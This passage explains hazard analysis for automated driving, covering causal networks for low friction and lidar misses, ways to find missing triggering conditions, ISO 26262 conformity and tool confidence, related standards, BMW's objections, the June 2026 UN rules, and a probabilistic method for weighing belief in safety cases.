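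This case identifies what engineers would have to record to estimate how dangerous low friction is. It gives no estimate itself, because it has a graph but no measurements. A program derived nine variables from the graph: the speed, the planned steering and acceleration, the tyres' type, temperature, pressure and wet grip, and two measures of how far the tyres slip. The car can measure or infer all nine. Weather is not on the list because, in this graph, the nine variables already block every path through which weather could distort the estimate.

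The list of variables to adjust for is correct only if the graph's arrows are correct. Slip can influence friction, but it can also result from low friction, since wheels slip more on ice. If the graph had an arrow from friction to slip, adjusting for slip would remove part of the effect that the engineers want to measure. Koopmann and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring time can create such circular influences, and they leave time-dependent graphs to later work. Their friction graph excludes other vehicles that influence the car for the same reason, so it could not describe the driver behind in the phantom braking example.

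Understanding the causes helps engineers choose countermeasures. One rule might forbid automated driving when at least 10 millimetres of rain or snow fall in an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. Another might require a distance of at least five metres from everyone else. Both could lower the average criticality, but the distance rule does not help a car sliding on an empty icy bend, and it may keep the car needlessly far from parked vehicles.

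In a smaller, invented example, heavy rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 40% to 60%, an increase of 0.2 or a factor of 1.5. If it never rained heavily, long braking distances would be 14% less common.

Koopmann and colleagues also considered an imaginary expert whose graph showed the wrong causes of heavy rain. Heavy rain was exactly as frequent in the expert's model as in the model that stood for reality, so comparing frequencies did not reveal the error, but comparing how the variables depend on one another did. A network can therefore correctly predict how often a condition occurs and still mislead engineers about how to prevent it.

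The definition of a driving condition affects the model's results. The American Meteorological Society counts rain as heavy above 7.6 millimetres an hour, while Germany's weather service sets the limit at 10. If 9 millimetres fall in an hour, two teams using these different definitions could classify the same recorded drive differently.

### A network for missed cars

Adee tested a causal network with real sensor data. A car carried four lidars on the corners of its roof, and a neural network used their signals to detect other cars. The recordings came mostly from European motorways, with some from city streets, and contained about 20,000 labelled instances. An instance counted as a miss if the neural network failed to detect a labelled car.

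Two lidar experts and two safety researchers gathered the knowledge for the graph. In it, occlusion, reflections and truncation (a car being partly outside the sensor's view) can each cause a miss. Reflections depend on the road surface and the light, both of which depend on the weather. The probabilities were then set to the shares observed in the data for each combination of conditions.

The position of the missed car also matters, since a miss nearby is usually more dangerous than one far away. Adee divided the surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and gave each cell its own tables. The chosen range contains 140 cells, with about 140 instances each on average. But the table for misses has 16 combinations of conditions, which leaves an average of about nine instances per combination in each cell, and some cells were empty.

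| Condition | Result | What the experts concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Many more misses when a car was largely hidden | Detect occlusion while driving and restrict the function when it is high |
| Reflections | Slightly more misses, but a second measure did not support the link | Collect more data |
| Truncation | Very few cases, all close to the vehicle | Collect more data |
| Rain | Slightly more misses than in sunshine | The recordings probably contained only light rain |

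Only the result for occlusion is clear, and the experts expected it. The study also covers only missed cars, whereas phantom braking starts when a sensor detects something that isn't there. Adee notes that for false detections by a radar on a motorway, experts would look at other conditions, such as tin cans and steel bridges. The graph for the same car would therefore have different nodes.

### Searching for conditions that the experts missed

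Adee also developed a way to find triggering conditions missing from the graph. A program learns the probabilities from 80% of the data and then looks for surprising outcomes in the other 20%. For each car in the test data, it calculates a p-value, which is the share of training cases whose outcome was at least as improbable.

Suppose that the training data contain 800 fully visible cars, of which the lidar missed 16, and 200 largely hidden cars, of which it missed 80. The probability of a miss is then 2% for a visible car and 40% for a hidden one. If the lidar misses a visible car in the test data, only 16 of the 1,000 training cases were as improbable, so the p-value is at most 1.7%. This is below the 5% threshold, so the program counts the miss as surprising.

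A single surprising outcome may be due to chance, so the program selects a scene if more than 5% of its cars have surprising outcomes. Experts then review the scene and decide whether the surprises were random or the cars have something in common. One selected scene contained cars loaded on a trailer and had labeling errors.

This threshold selects many scenes by chance, because one surprising outcome is enough for a scene to be selected. If 5% of outcomes were surprising, independently of one another, the program would select about 40% of scenes with ten cars even if nothing were missing from the graph. The method therefore reduces the number of scenes that experts have to inspect but cannot replace their judgement.

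If the experts suspect a new condition, they add it to the graph and repeat the test. A drop in the number of selected scenes supports the addition, but the experts make the final decision. Adee added traffic density this way. It is one of the labelled variables in the data set, so the people who labelled the recordings may already have known about it.

The test does not prove that dense traffic causes misses. Adee points out that it selects about the same number of scenes whether traffic density affects only misses or occlusion as well. But the difference matters for design, as the raised sensor example showed. To distinguish the two cases, the experts must test occlusion separately and judge which arrows make sense.

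### Uncertainty about what is missing

Section 6 distinguished randomness in the world from a lack of knowledge that more data can reduce. Adee adds ontological uncertainty, which means complete ignorance of something relevant. Engineers can measure how often a radar errs at bridges, but they won't know to do so if their model has no node for bridges. Volvo's system for detecting large animals, for example, could not handle kangaroos in Australia because they move irregularly.

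One way to represent such ignorance is to add an outcome called "unknown". Adee does this in an extended evidential network, in which experts can also assign probability to a group of outcomes when they can't decide between them. In an example with a lidar that detects cars, expert estimates lead to the following values.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Detected | 40.0% |
| Not detected | 11.6% |
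| Unknown | 11.6% |
| Either detected or not detected | 16.8% |
| Any of the three | 20.0% |

The experts fully commit only 40% to detection, and another 16.8% might also belong there, which would bring the total to 56.8%. The gap between 40% and 56.8% measures ordinary lack of knowledge. When the lidar performs badly, the gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 10 when it performs well, which suggests collecting more data on bad performance.

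The corresponding gap for ontological uncertainty is always zero, because the formula lets only the outcome "unknown" widen it, and "unknown" never overlaps with "detected". Analysts therefore have to read the 11.6% directly from the table, and that figure is based on guesswork. Adee accepts this, arguing that uncertainty that an algorithm could calculate would no longer be ontological.

The "unknown" outcome is therefore most useful for setting aside part of the risk budget for hazards that the model cannot describe. A team could later count the incidents on the road that match no node in the network to check whether this reserve was large enough.

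### Gaps that more data may not fill

Adee states that a discovery method can find a condition only if the condition has left traces in the data. If a condition affects one car in 100,000, a data set of 20,000 cars has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. A larger data set helps only if it covers the relevant conditions and objects. Adee's recordings have labels for missed cars, so more data of the same kind would not reveal a problem with kangaroos. Koopmann and colleagues note that drone footage of traffic may include very little rain or strong wind.

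Unmeasured causes are harder to deal with. If nobody had recorded traffic density in the example of the raised sensor, the engineers would have seen only that the detector misses 1.8% of visible objects. Recording ten times as many encounters would have made that estimate more precise, but it would not have corrected it to 2.2%. They might avoid the error with an experiment, such as fitting raised sensors to randomly chosen test cars. Koopmann and colleagues warn that experiments on public roads can endanger people and that nobody can responsibly create black ice there. A test track is safer, but the result applies to real traffic only if the same causes operate in both.

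A software update can also make a network out of date, but engineers have fewer tables to correct if the arrows run from cause to effect. Suppose a new detector halves the misses among partly hidden objects in the example, from 230 to 115. In a causal network, engineers replace the table for misses and keep those for traffic and occlusion, because the roads have not changed. If the arrow ran from misses to occlusion, they would also have to correct the occlusion table, because the share of missed objects that were partly hidden falls from 63% to 46%.

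The graph may also need new nodes. If the new detector also uses the brightness of the lidar's reflections, dark paint or dirt could become a triggering condition. Scenarios that engineers placed in area 1 after testing the old software could then be hazardous again. Running old recordings through the new software, as in section 8, will not reveal problems with conditions that are missing from those recordings.

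## How is such an analysis checked against the road-vehicle safety standards?

Data cannot reveal every gap in a hazard analysis, so ISO 26262 also requires people who did not write the analysis to check it. They compare it with each requirement in the standard, review its content, and assess whether the team can trust its software tools. A company that claims conformity must meet every requirement unless it can show that the requirement does not apply or that it has an acceptable reason for not meeting it.

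### Linking each requirement to evidence

ISO's contents list for Part 3 of the standard groups the HARA requirements under headings such as hazard identification, classification, safety goals and verification. To check conformity, engineers name the model element or document that meets each requirement. The table shows these for six requirements in the emergency brake example.

| Clause and requirement | Evidence in the project | Problem that a check could find |
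|---|---|---|
| 6.4.1: Analyse the item without its internal safety mechanisms | Item element with its functions and boundary | A C2 rating that relies on the planned plausibility check |
| 6.4.2: Describe the situations and find the hazards systematically | 162 situations, 15 malfunctions and the rules for removing combinations | A malfunction that no hazard links to |
| 6.4.3: Give reasons for severity, exposure and controllability | Rating fields of the 60 hazardous events | A class without a written reason |
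| 6.4.3: Determine the ASIL from the table | ASIL field of each event | S2, E4 and C3 listed as ASIL B |
| 6.4.4: Set a safety goal for every event with an ASIL | Links from events to goals | A goal with a lower ASIL than one of its events |
| 6.4.6: Verify the analysis | Review report with links to the events | A rating that somebody changed after the review |

A tool can find some of these problems, including wrong ASILs like the two in the racing car analysis in section 3. It can also find a missing reason, but a person has to judge whether a reason is good.

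A complete mapping shows that the team followed the process, but the team's ratings may still be wrong. One team may rate the phantom braking S2 and another S3, and both can fill in every row of the table. The mapping also can't reveal the accident in which a car skids off an icy bend, because the model has no element for it. ISO describes some of the standard's requirements as process requirements, which serve to demonstrate an organisation's capability.

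### Reviews inside and outside the team

In the verification review, engineers check whether the analysis fits the item definition, covers the hazardous events and agrees with the analyses of related items. For example, the team responsible for the same car's adaptive cruise control may have rated unwanted hard braking ASIL B. The people in the car behind face the same danger whichever function applies the brakes, so the two teams have to explain the difference between their ratings or remove it.

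Part 2 of the standard adds a confirmation review. The reviewer must be independent of the department that wrote the analysis with regard to management, resources and authority to release the product. For many other documents, the required degree of independence depends on the ASIL, but the HARA always requires the highest degree, even if every event was rated QM. The ASIL is itself a result of the HARA, so a team that underrated its hazards would otherwise also get a more lenient review.

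Independence protects the ratings from a project's budget and schedule pressures, but it doesn't make the reviewer's judgement more accurate. All twelve practitioners in the Warwick workshop were qualified, and their groups still differed by up to three levels. A reviewer who sees the finished ratings may accept them too easily. The review would be a stronger test if the reviewer rated a sample of events before seeing the team's ratings.

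### Confidence in software tools

Part 8 of the standard covers verification and confidence in software tools, among other subjects (ISO, 2026). Engineers first ask whether an error in a tool could introduce a safety-related mistake or hide one. If it could, they ask how likely somebody is to notice the error. The answers determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. The team can use a tool at level 1 as it is, but must qualify a tool at level 2 or 3, for instance by testing it against known results or showing that it worked reliably in earlier projects.

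A bug in the program that reduced 2,430 combinations to 60 in section 3 might delete a dangerous event. If engineers compare the program's results with those of a second, independently written program for the same step, they would very probably notice the bug, and level 1 is defensible. If nobody looks at the deleted combinations, the tool belongs at level 3.

Qualifying the tool does not validate the rules people give it. A flawless tool would still apply the rule from section 3 that deletes the accident on the icy bend, so reviewers have to find that mistake in the verification review.

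A language model that drafts hazardous events is harder to qualify because its answers can change from one run to the next, so passing a test once is weak evidence that it is reliable. The team can instead treat the output as a draft and have engineers check every line. Confidence in the result then depends on those engineers, who may not notice an event that the model left out.

### Where calculated probabilities can enter

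ISO 26262 prescribes the S, E and C classes and the table that turns them into an ASIL. Annex B of Part 3 contains the examples for each class and the numerical thresholds, such as 10% of operating time for E4. The annex is informative, meaning it explains the requirements without adding any, so a team may calculate a probability and use it as the reason for choosing a class.

The table does this for the phantom braking. The first two values are among the invented assumptions in section 8, and the injury figures are also invented.

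| Quantity | Calculated value | Threshold in the examples | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of driving time with a car close behind | 20% | More than 10% | E4 |
| Share of cases in which the driver behind avoids the collision | 75% | Less than 90% | C3 |
| Collisions with at least serious injuries | 15% | More than 10% | S2 |
| Collisions with critical or fatal injuries | 2% | More than 10% for S3 | Not S3 |

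The result is ASIL C, as in section 1, but a reviewer can now check the traffic data instead of arguing about what "high exposure" means. The calculation also shows when a class is uncertain. If the share of driving time were 9%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, the rule for cases of doubt would still give E4.

Werling and colleagues explain that a team seeking compliance is not allowed to derive an ASIL directly from the permitted failure rate, so it must still convert its estimates into classes. This conversion loses information, because a situation that takes up 11% of driving time and one that takes up 90% are both classed as E4. It also produces mismatches such as the ASIL B rating for the blocked lane in section 8.

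### What the other standards ask for

Besides ISO 26262, developers of automated driving have to consider four documents that also deal with hazards and numerical evidence.

| Document | Subject | Hazard analysis | Numerical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Functions that are inadequate without a fault | Identify hazards and the conditions that trigger them | A limit for the vehicle and, from Level 3 upwards, performance targets for its components |
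| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning in vehicles | Turn vehicle-level safety requirements into requirements for the AI component and its data | Target error rates, which engineers must already have derived from the vehicle's limit |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving at Levels 3 and 4 | Define the feature, the risk acceptance criteria and the safety requirements | Calculated collision rates, offered as an example |
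| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products | Argue in a safety case that the hazards are under control | Measures that the developer chooses and justifies, with no fixed injury limit |

Werling and colleagues criticise how these documents fit together. ISO 21448 suggests breaking the limit for the vehicle down into targets for its components, but they find it vague about how to do this and say it merely mentions essential methods such as simulation with random values. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from the component targets, so it does not explain the step either. In the phantom braking example, engineers might know that the car may brake without reason at most once in 100,000 kilometres, but they would still have to work out how often the camera's neural network can be allowed to report a false object.

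The newest of the three ISO documents in this chain of requirements, ISO/TS 5083, helps with part of this problem. Its final draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), has a section on validating a vehicle by calculating collision rates and another on collecting evidence for assumptions about injuries. It presents both as "example solutions", so a developer may choose another method. The published version also covers how to build a safety case in layers and how to apply the related standards.

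### BMW's two objections to ISO 26262

BMW's first objection is that ISO 26262 expects developers to remove every error they find, which is impossible for sensors. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre along the road. With enough testing, engineers will find a case where the system violates this requirement. They can make such cases rarer but can never rule them out for every combination of weather, light and clothing. The standard allows for unavoidable failures only if they are random hardware failures, for which it sets target rates.

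The standard also takes the specification as given. If the item definition does not mention potholes, driving into one too fast is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no safety goal for it.

The second objection is that ASIL decomposition, the rule for dividing a safety requirement between redundant parts, does not account for the benefit of combining imperfect sensors. It requires each part to be able to fulfil the original requirement alone. Suppose the car may miss at most one pedestrian in 10,000. In the example from section 6, none of the three sensors meets this limit alone, but a two-out-of-three vote does if the sensors fail independently.

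A defender of ISO 26262 can reply that BMW is criticising it for not managing the limits of fault-free sensors, when the standard covers faults and explicitly excludes nominal performance. Those limits are the subject of ISO 21448, which takes a separate approach on the grounds that insufficiencies need different measures from faults. Werling and colleagues agree that the measures differ but answer that much of the development work is the same, so keeping two sets of documents consistent adds effort and can leave gaps in responsibility.

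It is also reasonable to be strict about redundancy, because even a weak correlation between the sensors' errors makes joint failures several times as likely (see section 6). If a rule automatically gave credit for three sensors, teams could claim it without ever measuring the correlation. This justifies requiring evidence of independence, but it doesn't justify ignoring the benefit of redundancy.

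BMW's own solution extends the standard's calculation for random hardware failures, described in section 5, to sensor errors. Engineers may accept a deviation from a requirement if they describe the deviation with a measurable variable, such as detection distance, and include it in the simulation of the whole car. They still develop hardware and software according to ISO 26262. Because the car received regulatory approval on this basis, the objections show that conformity leaves a large part of the risk unexamined, not that a Level 3 car cannot conform to the standard.

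### The third edition

A new edition could change some of this. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, the hardware part, on 14 October 2026, so it runs until early January 2027. The ballot on Part 8 opened the same day.

Part 3 will be renamed from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry from DIN, the German standards institute. The entry lists Part 3 as a working draft, an earlier stage than a ballot. The new title suggests a broader scope but does not show whether the HARA or the ASIL table will change.

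The certification company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would not appear before 2027, and listed artificial intelligence among the topics it needed to cover. The 2018 edition remains in force until the third is published. The published scope of the new Part 5 still excludes nominal performance, so BMW's first objection would still apply. However, the same text refers to the 2018 editions of other parts, so ISO may have carried it over from the old version.

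### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Conforming to an ISO standard is voluntary, but a vehicle must be approved before it can be sold. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted the same requirements under two agreements because they have different member countries. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

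Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the waiting time as roughly one month, which was too short for this regulation.

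The global technical regulation does not bind carmakers directly. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that each country must adopt all or part of it into its own law or give reasons for not doing so. China published a mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The United States is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, and one proposed chapter covers safety cases.

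### What the UN rules require of a hazard analysis

The UN rules rest on a safety case. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on tests with fixed pass marks. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance figure.

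According to a summary of the draft by AAMVA, an association of North American vehicle authorities, manufacturers must use the safety case to systematically identify hazards and risks, document how the vehicle's design and operation reduce them, and provide evidence for each safety claim. A HARA, an STPA and a Bayesian network could all contribute to the safety case. An ASIL could not be sufficient alone, because the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, including risk that arises without any fault.

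Automated driving must also be at least as safe as a competent human driver, according to UN News. BMW's positive risk balance in section 7 instead uses the average driver for comparison.

The forum's experts have written guidance on how to apply the rules, and the version for its November 2026 session covers the structure of the safety case. Earlier proposals, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, show what an assessor might look for:

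- Manufacturers can judge how well their tests cover reality by road environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, but none of these is enough alone.
- If the system is involved in a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause.
- A performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity.

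Suppose a test car brakes for the steel bridge and another car hits it from behind. Under the second proposal, the manufacturer would have to trace the braking to the rule for a blinded camera and show that it had changed the rule, rather than simply blame the driver behind. The third proposal calls for the kind of estimate described in section 8 but sets no numerical limit.

Root causes are harder to find in an end-to-end system, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera picture to choosing the manoeuvre. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan proposed examining whether such systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are difficult to reproduce and explain. These systems also lack the separate components that an engineer needs for the fault tree in section 5.

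Monitoring after sale can reveal what is missing from the safety case, but crashes are too rare to give quick results. The European Commission therefore presented research on warning signs, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The records come from human drivers, so these measures may work less well for an automated system that keeps a safe following distance but brakes unnecessarily for bridges.

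In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning "rather than the definitive validation of this technology". The experts are planning further work, including on safety case requirements.

### How much to believe a safety case

An assessor has to decide whether a safety case is convincing. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) proposes calculating how strongly the evidence supports the case's conclusion. A safety case consists of linked arguments, and the conclusion of one can be a premise of the next. Neither the premises nor the step from them to the conclusion is completely certain.

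Graydon and Holloway examined twelve earlier methods for putting numbers on this uncertainty. They repeated the published examples where they could, then altered the safety cases to see how the results changed. Every method whose examples they could reproduce gave unrealistic values for at least one altered case. Some methods still gave high belief in a conclusion when a crucial premise was known to be false.

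This happens because an ordinary Bayesian network needs a probability that the conclusion is true although a premise is false. Experts can rarely estimate that number, and a generous guess keeps the belief high. Nešić and colleagues leave this part out and calculate only a lower limit. In simplified form, for a conclusion Q and premises A₁ to Aₙ, it is

P(Q) ≥ P(Q | A₁, …, Aₙ) × P(A₁, …, Aₙ),

where the last term is the probability that all the premises are true.

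Suppose a manufacturer claims that its emergency brake activates without reason at most once in 100,000 kilometres. The argument for this claim has three premises, to which experts assign invented probabilities.

| Premise | Belief |
|---|---|
| The test roads represent the roads that customers use | 95% |
| The recordings contain every case of unwanted braking | 98% |
| The cars on sale have the software that was tested | 99% |

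If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 92.2%. If the experts are 97% sure that the claim then follows, the lower limit on the claim's probability is 0.97 × 92.2% ≈ 89%. If somebody then discovers that the test roads had no steel bridges and rejects the first premise, the lower limit falls to zero, because the argument no longer supports the claim, even though the claim may still be true.

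Nešić and colleagues tested their method with the same changes that had exposed flaws in earlier methods, and the belief values responded as expected. They also set rules that a safety case must follow before the calculation starts, so that contradictions and gaps do not distort the result. The test shows that the method avoids known mistakes, but not that claims with a belief of 90% are true nine times out of ten. Checking that would require many safety cases with known outcomes.

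The result also depends on how finely a team divides the argument. If fifty independent premises are each believed at 99%, the probability that all of them are true is only 61%. So a team that writes down every assumption can get a lower value than a team that hides the same assumptions in three broad premises. The figure is therefore unsuitable for ranking manufacturers or setting a fixed pass mark. It is more useful within one safety case, where an assessor can see which doubtful premise lowers the belief most and ask for better evidence for it.
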